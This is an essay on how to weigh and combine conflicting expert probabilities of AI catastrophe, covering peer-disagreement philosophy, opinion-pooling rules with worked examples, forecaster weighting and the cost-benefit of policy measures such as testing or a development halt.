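Elga replied in 2010 that a basic rule for forming beliefs has to make an exception for itself. He compares it with a consumer magazine that rates both toasters and other consumer magazines. If the magazine recommended some toasters but also told readers to follow a rival that recommends different ones, its advice would be contradictory, so it has to rank itself first. Critics find this exception suspiciously convenient. Christensen instead accepts that supporters of the equal weight view should sometimes lose confidence in it, but says this doesn't show that the view is false, because people can have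 reason to doubt a true principle.

The objection matters less in practice than in theory, because someone who is unsure whether to compromise fully or hold firm has good reason to compromise partly. Doubts about equal weight would therefore not justify Yael or Blake in leaving their beliefs unchanged.

### Should they hold firm?

Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that disagreement with a peer need not change a belief. In his view, Yael's evidence about AI consists of experiments, theory and history. Her belief is her response to that evidence, so treating it as a further reason would count the evidence twice. Blake's belief is his response to the same evidence, so Kelly sees no reason to count it either. Whoever judged the evidence correctly may therefore keep their belief. The other person should change their mind because of the evidence, not because of the disagreement.

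Kelly also points out that chance often determines whether anyone disagrees. If a tyrant had killed everyone who would have objected to a theory, the theory would face no dissent, but the arguments for it would be no better. It seems odd for the reasonableness of a belief to depend on who happens to be alive to dispute it.

Critics reply that people's responses are evidence about what the evidence supports, just as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature. If two people have equally good thermometers that give different readings, neither should trust their own more because it is theirs. Steadfastness also offers little guidance, because it permits Yael to keep her 22.9% if she has reasoned well, and Blake feels just as sure as she does that he has reasoned well.

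A defender can answer that two people who feel equally sure are not always equally justified. A student who has proved a theorem correctly knows that it is true, even if another student is just as confident in a faulty proof. This answer works in mathematics, where a correct proof is decisive for anyone who understands it. But nobody in the AI dispute has anything like a proof, and Yael would be relying on a kind of overall judgement that nobody has shown to be reliable.

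Some philosophers think the same evidence can make more than one credence reasonable, especially for people with different starting assumptions. If so, Yael and Blake may disagree without either having made a mistake. But showing that both answers are reasonable does not show which is more accurate, so it doesn't much help someone who wants to know how likely catastrophe is.

### Counting the evidence and the disagreement

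By 2010 Kelly had adopted a position between the two, which he calls the total evidence view. He now accepts that a peer's opinion is evidence, but holds that the original evidence still counts. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 20%, and two careless people have reached 70% and 90%. If they followed the equal weight view by simply averaging their credences, they would settle on 80%. Kelly finds it absurd that their unreasonable beliefs should become reasonable just because they learned each other's opinions.

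Supporters of equal weight answer that their principle covers only how to respond to a disagreement. Following it does not correct earlier mistakes, so two people who average their mistaken beliefs can still be wrong to hold the result. This reply seems fair, and it brings the two views closer than they first appear.

The usual complaint about the total evidence view is that it gives no formula. To know how far to move her belief, Yael would have to know how well she first judged the evidence, which is what she and Blake disagree about. Kelly can reply that a correct account of reasonable belief need not give instructions that anyone can follow, just as a correct account of good medicine need not enable everyone to cure patients.

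His view at least explains why disagreement should matter more on some questions than others. When the direct evidence is strong, as it was for the claim that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, one colleague's doubts should have little effect on someone who has checked the calculation. On AI catastrophe, the direct evidence is weak and most of the theory is untested, so the opinions of other careful people should count for more.

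Kelly also accepts that the agreement of many independent peers can outweigh one person's reading of the evidence. Neither group in the study had that advantage, because the organisers picked participants for their opinions and decided in advance to have eleven on each side. Over the eight weeks, participants could learn that able people on the other side knew their arguments and were still not convinced, so anyone who had dismissed that side as ignorant no longer had grounds to do so.

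### Are the two groups epistemic peers?

Equal weight applies only between peers, and Elga thinks people on opposite sides of a large dispute often aren't peers. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible and about many related questions, such as whether people have souls. Even when Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is wrong about nearly all the related questions. She therefore has no reason to expect Beth to be as reliable as she is on abortion, and doesn't have to give Beth's opinion equal weight.

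This only partly fits the AI dispute. Yael's and Blake's groups did disagree about many connected questions, including rapid economic growth, the abilities METR might find and when AI will displace humans. But unlike Ann and Beth, who disagree about almost everything relevant, the two groups also agreed on a good deal. They gave nearly the same median chance of powerful AI by 2100. Both put the chance of a theoretical solution to the alignment problem by 2030 at 5%, and they made similar forecasts about whether AI would do advanced programming and whether AI risk would become a partisan issue. A concerned participant could reasonably treat the sceptics as peers on technology and politics in general but doubt their judgement about the goals AI systems will develop.

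Elga's argument also risks letting people listen less the more deeply they disagree, because it allows them to discount anyone who disagrees with them about enough related questions. Members of any closed group could protect their opinions this way. Elga can reply that if Ann sets aside every claim she and Beth dispute, she has almost nothing left to judge Beth by.

Forecasting records give these two groups some neutral evidence about each other's judgment. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on short-run questions, although the specialists did better on AI progress. Several of the concerned participants also had strong public forecasting records. These records don't show that either group can predict catastrophe, but they give each some reason not to dismiss the other.

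A participant can therefore set aside her own reasoning about AI and ask how likely the other side is to have the better estimate. The table shows the average of the two estimates, weighted by that probability, under the simplifying assumption that one of them is correct. It also includes a third person, who starts at 99% and considers Blake's estimate.

| Chance that the other side is right | Yael, starting at 22.9% | Blake, starting at 0.2% | Someone starting at 99% |
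|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22.7% | 0.4% | 98% |
| 10% | 20.6% | 2.5% | 89% |
| 50% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 50% |

A doubt of 10% barely affects Yael's estimate but makes Blake's twelve times as high. It also cuts the third person's odds of catastrophe from 99 to 1 to about 8 to 1. People near either end of the scale therefore most need to consider that they might be wrong. If Blake has already allowed for this and his final answer is still 0.2%, he must think there is less than a 1% chance that Yael's figure is right. That is a lot of confidence when the person who disagrees knows his arguments and has thought seriously about the subject.

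This kind of averaging lets anyone push other people's estimates up by naming a high number. Blake should therefore weigh Yael's estimate according to her knowledge, independence and record, and she should weigh his the same way.

### What if someone has no opinion to defend?

Unlike Yael and Blake, most people who wonder about AI catastrophe have not spent weeks on the evidence, and any leaning they have may come from the last article they read. Steadfastness does not justify their siding with whichever expert they find more agreeable, because Kelly allows only someone who has judged the evidence well to hold firm. A layperson has to decide how to divide her trust among other people's views rather than how far to move from her own.

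*Epistemic modesty* usually means trusting experts' judgement over one's own. A doctoral researcher who studies AI risk describes what this is like in *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*. He notices that his opinion changes with whatever he is reading, and that people who know far more than he does disagree with each other. He gives a 5% to 95% chance that AI will reach human level at important tasks within 10 to 40 years, and a 0.1% to 95% chance of permanent catastrophe if it does. Multiplying the two ranges gives a 0.005% to roughly 90% chance that both happen.

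Such a wide range honestly describes his uncertainty, but it gives him little help with a decision. To bet, he would need a single number, which he could reach only by deciding which parts of the range are more plausible. One thing he says would help is the opinion of a clearly qualified person who has considered the arguments against her own position, especially if she disagrees with her close colleagues. A member of Yudkowsky's institute who agrees with Yudkowsky would hardly affect him.

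He also looks for points that experts concede to the other side, and thinks many sceptics about AI risk accept much of what worried people claim. In the adversarial collaboration, for example, the sceptics gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100. A layperson who had rejected the warnings because she thought such systems were impossible would learn that even these sceptics don't share her reason.

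#### Lewis against Yudkowsky

Gregory Lewis argued for a strong form of modesty in his 2017 essay "In Defence of Epistemic Modesty". He recommends adopting the view that experts generally hold, even when one's own reasoning leads to a different one. A person's opinion isn't more accurate because it is her own. Most cranks also feel that they have found a mistake the experts missed, so Lewis thinks she should trust that feeling in herself only about as much as she would in someone else with her knowledge and record.

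In the same year, Yudkowsky published a book against this kind of modesty, *Inadequate Equilibria*, in which he argues that an expert consensus is only as reliable as the incentives that produce it. He doesn't expect to outguess short-term share prices, because anyone who spots an error in them can make money by correcting it, but nobody gets rich by correcting a central bank. He had believed the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, and when Japan's economy improved after the bank changed course in 2013, he took that as confirmation. In another example, his partner's winter depression had not responded to the usual light box. He could find no study of whether far more light would work, so he filled their home with bright bulbs, and she got better.

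Both examples are weaker than they look. On Japan, Yudkowsky was siding with some professional economists against others, which is easier than seeing what a whole profession has missed. As for the bulbs, one recovery is not enough to show that they caused it. Yudkowsky also chose both examples himself, and Lewis replies to such cases that people remember the times they beat the experts much better than the times they didn't.

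Yudkowsky's stronger argument is that a modest person still has to decide who the experts are, and she can't do that without using her own judgement. On AI, she could adopt the 10% estimate of the machine-learning researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, the safety leaders' 25% or the tournament superforecasters' figure of less than 1%. Lewis's rule works well where there is a consensus to adopt, but on this question it mostly leaves her with the problem of choosing whom to believe.

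Yudkowsky's test of incentives is more useful, if people apply it to all sides. A reassuring consensus among AI companies deserves some suspicion, as does an alarming one among safety organisations, because both have a financial interest in what they predict.

#### Impressions and all-things-considered credences

Lewis suggests a practice that keeps some of the benefits of both approaches. He distinguishes what a person believes "by her own lights" from what she believes all things considered. The first, which others call her independent impression, is the credence she would have if she ignored other people's opinions and went by the arguments as they seem to her. Her all-things-considered credence also allows for those opinions and for her own chance of error. Yael might say that her impression is 23% but that, because of people like Blake, she would bet as if the figure were 15%.

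Keeping experts' own impressions separate from the beliefs they hold after deferring to others prevents people from counting the same opinion several times. Suppose five experts have impressions of 2%, 2%, 2%, 2% and 42%, and each then defers to the group's average of 10%. If they report only that figure, a newcomer sees five experts who agree on 10%, though none of them reached it from the evidence. She also cannot see that one of them may know something the others have missed. If they report their impressions, she can see that they disagree and ask why.

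Stating an impression separately from an all-things-considered credence also protects unusual ideas. A researcher can tell her colleagues that an argument leads her to 42% without claiming that they should all act as if 42% were right. The separation is never complete, because people form their impressions partly by reading each other. People can also use it to excuse bold claims, by presenting an alarming or reassuring number in public and calling it only an impression when challenged. Decisions should rest on the all-things-considered credence, because it uses everything a person knows.

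It is unclear whether participants in the adversarial collaboration reported their impressions or their all-things-considered credences. The questions about cruxes asked for "your probability", which could mean either. If Blake reported an impression, his 0.2% may be compatible with giving Yael's opinion considerable weight, and the groups' failure to converge is less surprising. If he reported his all-things-considered credence, he gave her opinion almost no weight. The same uncertainty affects nearly every p(doom) experts have stated publicly, so a layperson should ask which kind it is before deciding how far to trust it.

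## How can conflicting expert probabilities be combined into one?

Pooling experts' conflicting probabilities, or combining them into one, requires a rule. The choice of rule can change the estimated probability of AI catastrophe nearly twentyfold, because some rules give a small minority a lot of influence and others give it none.

The two simplest rules are the median, which lies halfway between the two middle answers if the number of answers is even, and the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, of the n probabilities:

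mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

For the geometric mean of odds, the reader first turns each probability p into odds, o = p ÷ (1 − p). She then multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root, and turns the result back into a probability:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = O ÷ (1 + O)

In the adversarial collaboration of 2023, the concerned group ended with a median of 20% and the sceptics with 0.12%. The arithmetic mean and median of these two figures are both about 10%. The geometric mean of their odds, 0.25 and 0.0012, is the square root of 0.0003, or 0.0173, which converts to a probability of 1.7%.

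If nine experts say 0.5% and a tenth says 90%, the mean is (9 × 0.5% + 90%) ÷ 10, or about 9.5%. The odds are about 0.005 for each of the nine and 9 for the tenth. The tenth root of the product of all ten odds is 0.0106, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.1%. The median is 0.5%, the same as it would be without the tenth expert. The table shows the results for other answers from the tenth expert.

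| Answers | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0.5%, one at 90% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| Nine at 0.5%, one at 99.9% | 0.5% | 10.4% | 1.7% |
| Nine at 0.5%, one at one in a billion | 0.5% | 0.45% | 0.11% |
| Nine at 0.5%, one at zero | 0.5% | 0.45% | 0% |

When most answers are low, one pessimist can multiply the arithmetic mean by about twenty, but one optimist, however confident, can lower it by only a tenth. The geometric mean of odds responds to both. The median does not change until the dissenters make up half the group, and then it jumps. With four of the ten experts at 90% it is still 0.5%, with five it is 45%, and with six it is 90%.

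### What does each rule assume?

The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one expert has the right model of the world and the reader has no idea which. She then gives 20% and 0.12% a 50% chance each of being right, which averages to about 10%. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean on these grounds. This assumption fits the AI dispute fairly well, since the two groups in the collaboration started with very different views of how fast the world changes.

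But the simple mean also assumes that each expert is equally likely to be the one who is right. In a counterexample from a reply to the essay, nine people say that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. Nobody should give the tenth person a 10% chance of being right about a lottery. Taking the simple mean of ten experts on AI gives a lone pessimist that same chance, so it makes sense only for someone who believes the pessimist is that likely to be right.

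The geometric mean of odds has a different advantage. It gives the same result whether a reader pools the forecasts before or after updating on new evidence, provided both groups agree on how strong the evidence is. Suppose they agree that a discovery is four times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The 20% rises to 50% and the 0.12% to 0.48%, and pooling these gives 6.5%. Pooling the old figures first gives 1.7%, which the discovery also raises to 6.5%. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters. Pooling first and then updating gives 31%, while updating first and then pooling gives 25%.

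A defender of the arithmetic mean can explain this difference. The discovery surprised the concerned group less than the sceptics, so it is also evidence that the concerned group has the right model. Someone who gave each group a 50% chance of being right should now give the concerned group 61%. The weighted mean of the new figures is then 31%, the same as before. So the arithmetic mean handles new evidence correctly as long as the reader also updates her trust in the experts.

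Neither rule is right when the experts have independent evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who both start at 50% and then separately find evidence that lowers them to 25%. Each has evidence of 3 to 1 against the claim. Their combined evidence is 9 to 1 against it, so the combined probability should be 10%, although the median and both means give 25%. If both had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined probability should be 50%. Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, recommend geometric pooling when experts share their information and a multiplicative rule when each has private information. They think the arithmetic mean can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of reaching accurate beliefs. The case where one expert has the right model but we don't know which looks like an exception. Most experts on AI have read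 the same public material, so multiplying their evidence would count much of it many times.

#### Zeros

If any expert gives a probability of zero, the geometric mean of odds is also zero, which is sometimes right. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, describe two people with the same starting credences about two tosses of a coin. One sees the first toss land heads, and the other sees the second land tails. Each gives zero to the sequences she has ruled out, so the geometric pool correctly gives heads-then-tails a probability of one. The arithmetic mean gives it only one-third.

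In that example, a person who answers zero is reporting something they saw. Jensen Huang was not doing that when he promised a zero per cent chance of doom, and it would be absurd for his answer to cancel everyone else's. Surveys have the same problem, because some people type 0% when they mean a small fraction of a percent. An analyst can replace each zero with a small number, but the choice of number matters. If nine experts say 10% and one says zero, the geometric mean of odds gives 8% when the zero is replaced with 1%, and 3.4% when it is replaced with one in a million. The arithmetic mean is about 9% either way.

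### Can one rule have all the attractive properties?

Besides respecting shared updating, a rule should ideally give an event the same probability however the questioner divides up the alternatives. The geometric rule fails this test. Suppose one expert gives extinction 18% and permanent disempowerment without extinction 2%, and another gives them 2% and 18%. Both put the chance of existential catastrophe at 20%, so a reader who pools those totals gets 20%. If she instead pools the separate outcomes geometrically and rescales the results to add up to 100%, she gets 6.5% for each kind of catastrophe, or 13% in total. The total falls only because the question was split into more parts, whereas the arithmetic mean gives 20% either way.

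In 1984 the statistician Christian Genest proved that this conflict has no good solution. Suppose a rule must give the same result whether the experts update on shared evidence before or after their probabilities are combined, and that result must not depend on how the outcomes are divided. With at least three possible outcomes, and under some mild technical conditions, the only rules that meet both requirements are dictatorships, which always copy one chosen expert.

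Dietrich and List show that if the pooled probability of each event may depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event, and the rule must preserve certain unanimous opinions, then the rule must be a weighted arithmetic mean. If experts give yes-or-no verdicts instead of probabilities, the only rule that meets similar conditions is dictatorship, which always adopts the same expert's verdicts. So it is easier to combine the views of experts who say 20% and 0.12% than of experts who say only that AI will or won't cause a catastrophe. But anyone who combines probabilities must still give up at least one attractive property, and has to decide which matters least for the question at hand.

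### Which rule forecasts better?

The geometric mean of odds has usually done better on questions whose outcomes are now known. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues tested several rules on the forecasts of about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. They got better results still by extremizing, which means pushing the pooled probability further from 50%.

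A later comparison used about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. It measured error by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. The geometric mean of odds scored 0.116, the median 0.121 and the arithmetic mean 0.122. All three rules gave more weight to recent forecasts. Without that weighting, their scores rose to between 0.130 and 0.138, so weighting by recency mattered more than the choice of rule.

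These results are of little help in choosing a rule for combining forecasts of extinction. On most forecasting questions, typical answers lie between 5% and 95%, where the rules give nearly the same result. In a 1978 experiment with general-knowledge questions and answers in that range, David Seaver found little difference between them. The geometric mean also tends to give more extreme results than the arithmetic mean, so it will score better whenever forecasters are too cautious, as the Metaculus community was in its early years. Metaculus users also tended to overestimate how often events would happen, which favoured rules that gave lower numbers. Nobody knows whether experts on AI catastrophe make either mistake.

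### Can tested experts get more weight?

Forecasting skill is fairly stable, so past accuracy is a sensible basis for weighting experts' probabilities. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, by Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, studies two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament and describes growing evidence that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate.

The best-known method of this kind is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology. Analysts have used it on risks such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. Each expert answers the questions of interest and about ten test questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that she is 90% sure contains the true value.

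The analyst then scores each expert on calibration and information. Calibration measures how well the true values fit her stated ranges. If five out of ten true values fall outside her 90% ranges, she is almost certainly overconfident, since someone whose ranges were accurate would miss five or more in only about one of every 600 sets of ten questions. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, because anyone can be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration is too poor. The combined distribution is the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' distributions.

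Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 professional studies. They set the weights using most of the test questions and checked them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. A lone dissenter could receive a high weight under this system, because the weights depend on accuracy, not on how many people agree with her.

Suitable test questions for AI catastrophe are hard to find, because they should require the same knowledge as the main question, and no settled question is about people losing control of systems more capable than they are. An analyst could use questions about AI progress, but then the choice of questions would largely determine the weights. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts predicted the four results on AI progress better than the superforecasters did, but the groups were about equal across all the settled questions. The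 median probability of extinction through AI was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Weighting the two medians equally gives an arithmetic mean of 1.7%. Weighting them by the four results on AI progress, treated as independent, gives almost 3%.

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review ways to identify good forecasters when questions take too long to resolve. They consider past accuracy, psychological traits, behavior such as how often forecasters update, and intersubjective measures, which compare a person's answers with those of her peers. According to *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, intersubjective measures avoid some of the noise from chance in how events turn out. They can also be used to score people before anyone knows the outcome. But a measure that rewards closeness to the group's average will give a dissenter a low score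 even if she is right. Using it to weight opinions on AI catastrophe would partly assume that the majority is right, when the reader wants to know how much weight the minority deserves.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

"A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem" (2017), by Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, describes a method that can favour a minority answer. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give the same one. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people gave a different one.

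Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65% say yes and predict on average that 80% will agree with them. The other 35% know about Harrisburg, but they also know that most people don't, so they predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction is that 76.5% will say yes and 23.5% no. In fact 35% say no, so "no" is surprisingly popular, and it is correct.

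Prelec and his co-authors tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, artwork prices and dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions. It made about a fifth fewer errors than following the majority.

The method works if people reason well from their evidence and understand roughly what others would believe if each answer were true. People who are unsure which answer is true allow for the other one being correct, and if it were, fewer people would choose the answer that is actually true. Their predictions therefore tend to understate its popularity. But an answer can also be surprisingly popular for reasons unrelated to its truth. If 3% of people say the Earth is flat and everyone expects only 1% to say so, the method selects "flat" as the correct answer.

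Both problems matter for AI. Pessimists know they are in the minority, like the minority in the Philadelphia example, but nearly everyone else who has seen the published surveys knows this too. Experts who know the survey results can predict their colleagues' answers quite well, so no answer will be much more common than they predict. If near-certainty of doom turned out to be twice as common as researchers expected, this might mean that the pessimists know something others don't, or only that they don't share their views at work.

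The greater problem is that nobody yet knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe, whereas some people do know the capital of Pennsylvania. The method can find only the answer that the group's evidence best supports. For a yes-or-no question about the future, that answer should be "no" whether the evidence supports a 1% chance or a 40% chance, so it can't settle the disagreement, which is about how likely a catastrophe is. Researchers could try a version that asks for probabilities, but they could not check its results on extinction as they can check a list of capitals.

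### When a forecast about colleagues looks like a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute also asks experts about their colleagues' answers, but it does so to make vague questions scoreable. In 2025 it described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to its expert panel and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each as the closest match to reality at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

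Yarrow Bouchard raised the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal then worked out how far apart the two quantities could be. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel's most common verdict has a 90% chance of being "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. She should then give a "rapid" verdict a probability of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%.

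The actual question asked for a share of panellists, which is different again. An expert might expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% if it isn't. If she gives rapid progress only a 4% chance, she should predict that about 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Someone who gives it a 23% chance and trusts every panellist to judge correctly could give the same answer.

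Mixing up the two could distort estimates of risk. The panel's median probability of catastrophe by 2100 is 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slower. Combining these medians gives an overall risk of 3.8% if the chance of rapid progress is 23%, but 2.3% if that chance is 4%.

The Institute corrected its wording after the criticism. It defended the question, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. It also said that the error did not affect the report's main findings, which seems fair for a report with many other questions. But at least one respondent said he had misread the question, and titotal suspects many others did too, since the descriptions of the scenarios ran to more than three pages. If so, the 23% mixes answers to different questions, and correcting the report cannot separate them. titotal recommends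 asking experts for their own probability as well as their forecast of the panel's verdict.

### What does a single number hide?

The arithmetic mean of experts' probabilities doesn't show how much the experts disagree. Ten experts who all say 10% have the same mean as nine who say 1% and one who says 91%, even though everyone in the second group thinks the risk is either small or overwhelming and no one in the first group does.

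In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Bates argued that averages hide something similar in estimates of AI risk. The essay uses a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which six steps must all happen for AI to escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying the average estimates gives an 18.7% probability of catastrophe.

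Bates then drew one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Each result represents a possible world with its own level of risk. Just over half of these worlds had a risk below 3%, about 5% had a risk of 50% or more, and the geometric mean of all the results was 1.6%. The results lean towards low risk because one low answer makes the whole product low. Five answers of 60% and one of 1% multiply to less than 0.1%, and no other step can make up for the 1%, because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

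The full range of results is informative, but it doesn't support Bates's claim that 1.6% is the best estimate of the risk. Because Bates drew the six answers independently, the arithmetic mean of the simulated risks must still be about 18.7%. The drop to 1.6% comes entirely from using the geometric mean. If the real world is equally likely to be any of the simulated ones, the overall chance of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean. Most of that chance comes from the few dangerous worlds, even though low-risk worlds are more common.

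The assumption that answers can be drawn independently is doubtful, as Bates acknowledges, because someone who thinks AI systems will be hard to align may also think they will be hard to contain. Suppose there are only two steps, and half of the respondents give both 90% while the other half give both 10%. If each person's answers are kept together, the risk is 81% for half of them and 1% for the rest, a mean of 41%. Drawing the answers separately mixes optimists with pessimists and lowers the mean to 25%. When Bates asked respondents directly for the overall risk, their average was 23.2%, somewhat above 18.7%. We would expect this difference if their answers to the steps were related, but it could have other causes.

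The lean towards low risk also depends on how the model divides the problem. If several things must all go right for humanity to survive, the same procedure would produce many worlds where survival is unlikely. Bates tried a four-step version of Carlsmith's model and found fewer low-risk worlds but a similar geometric mean. That test still assumed that every step is necessary for catastrophe, and the model leaves out the possibility that people contain one dangerous system but not the next. The 42 respondents were also volunteers from a community that worries about AI, so their answers may be spread differently from those of experts.

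Another way to preserve disagreement is to report a range. *Opinion Pooling*, a philosophical survey, discusses imprecise probabilities, which represent a group's opinion by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The result for the adversarial collaboration might be "between 0.12% and 20%". A range shows the disagreement, but a lone dissenter can affect it as much as half the group would. Publishing every answer avoids this if the zeros are visible and each person's answers to related questions are kept together. Readers could then see how many experts hold each view and combine the answers using whichever rule suits their assumptions.

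## What should be done while the experts disagree?

An improbable danger can still be worth guarding against. Most people who insure their homes against fire expect never to make a claim. Similarly, a government can act before it knows which experts are right about AI, but it has to judge whether the benefits of a particular measure outweigh its drawbacks, given the probabilities that seem reasonable.

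### When is a measure worth its cost?

As with research, a measure is worth taking if its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

credence × share of the risk removed × loss > cost

US regulators value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, and the United States is considering two measures. Independent testing of new AI models would cost $5 per person, or about $1.7 billion in total, and remove a thousandth of the risk. A long halt to developing the most capable systems would cost $50,000 per person in lost growth and remove a tenth of the risk. The table shows what each measure would be worth per person.

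| Credence in catastrophe | Benefit of testing (cost $5) | Benefit of a halt (cost $50,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 | $1,000 |
| 2% | $200 | $20,000 |
| 17% | $1,700 | $170,000 |

Testing is worth doing at all three credences, so these experts have no reason to argue about it. The halt is worthwhile only at credences above 5%, so the expert at 17% should support it and the other two should oppose it.

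A reader commenting on an essay by the writer Richard Hanania argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, because both are far too high. In the example, the argument holds for testing but not for the halt.

How much a measure would reduce the risk matters as much as how large one thinks the risk is. If the halt removed half of the risk, it would be worthwhile for anyone who put the risk above 1%, so the people who estimate 2% and 17% would both support it. If it removed only a fiftieth, the threshold would be 25% and both would oppose it. Two experts who disagree about a halt may therefore learn more by discussing how much risk it would remove than by comparing their p(doom).

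In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) made a more careful calculation of this kind. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. That could justify spending 5% of GDP a year if the danger falls within the next two decades, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if one gives no weight to the welfare of future generations.

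Jones also points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. That shows how much Americans have given up for safety before, but not that doing so was wise. Americans also knew roughly what reduced infections, whereas nobody knows how much spending another $300 billion a year on AI safety research would reduce the risk.

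Another of Hanania's readers noticed a problem with all these sums. Some optimistic forecasts probably assume that governments will restrict AI. Suppose an expert thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1% if governments act and 11% if they don't, and is 90% sure that they will act. She believes that government action lowers the risk by ten percentage points, but her overall estimate of 2% could make action seem unnecessary. Policymakers should therefore ask experts to estimate the risk both with and without the measure under consideration.

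### An aircraft that its engineers distrust

In 2023, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers of the *New York Times* whether they would board a plane if half of the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing. They were drawing on the 2022 AI Impacts survey.

The passenger in the comparison does not need to know which engineers are correct to decide whether to board. Suppose missing the flight would cost her $1,000 and she values her life at $10 million. She should stay off the plane if the chance of a crash is above 1 in 10,000. Now suppose only one engineer in twenty warns her, he puts the chance of a crash at 10%, and she thinks there is only a 1% chance that he is right. That alone gives a crash risk of 0.1%, ten times her limit, so she should stay off the plane even though she thinks he is almost certainly wrong.

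Aircraft engineers know much more about crashes than AI researchers know about AI catastrophe. They have records of millions of flights, and they can test a wing until it breaks. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the model in March 2019. Investigators traced both crashes to software that pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, and US regulators let the plane fly again after Boeing changed the software. An AI researcher who gives catastrophe a 10% chance has no comparable records and cannot point to a known fault. Most of the AI researchers surveyed had not built the leading systems, so they were more like aeronautical engineers in general than the engineers who built a particular plane.

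The other weakness of the comparison is that a passenger who refuses to board can take the next flight, while a society that gives up advanced AI may also give up medical treatments and economic growth. If only one country gives it up, the others can carry on and expose everyone to the same risk. But the comparison also favors AI in one respect, because a passenger who distrusts a plane can stay on the ground, and nobody can opt out of a global catastrophe.

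### What might restrictions cost?

In slides from November 2025, Jones also estimates how much risk people should accept for the benefits of AI. He imagines a technology that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, people should accept a risk of up to 33%. If extra income loses its value faster than that, which he finds more plausible for people who are already rich, the limit falls to 2% or less. But if AI also halved the death rate, even these more cautious people should accept a risk of about 25%, because dying of cancer is as bad for a person as being killed by AI.

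That last result counts only the deaths of people now alive as the harm of extinction. Anyone who also wants humanity to continue should accept much less risk. The result also compares building AI with never building it, whereas most proposals are for a delay. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could halve that number, a ten-year delay would lead to about 300 million more deaths, or 3.6% of the people now living. Counting only those people, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 3.6 percentage points to prevent more deaths than it caused. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 17% could believe that a delay would do this, but someone who puts it at 2% could not, because even removing the whole risk would lower it by only 2 points.

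One commenter on Hanania's essay replies that in many of the futures where humanity survives, AI never becomes very capable and so produces no miracle cures. If someone gives extinction a 10% chance overall but thinks there is only a 50% chance that AI will become powerful enough to cure most diseases or kill everyone, then the risk to weigh against the benefits is 20%, the chance of extinction if AI becomes that powerful.

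Restrictions could themselves be dangerous. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a choice between falling behind rivals and losing control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks a slowdown may be necessary, but he added that it must not look like collusion between the leading laboratories or like regulation written for their benefit, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions to increase existential risk.

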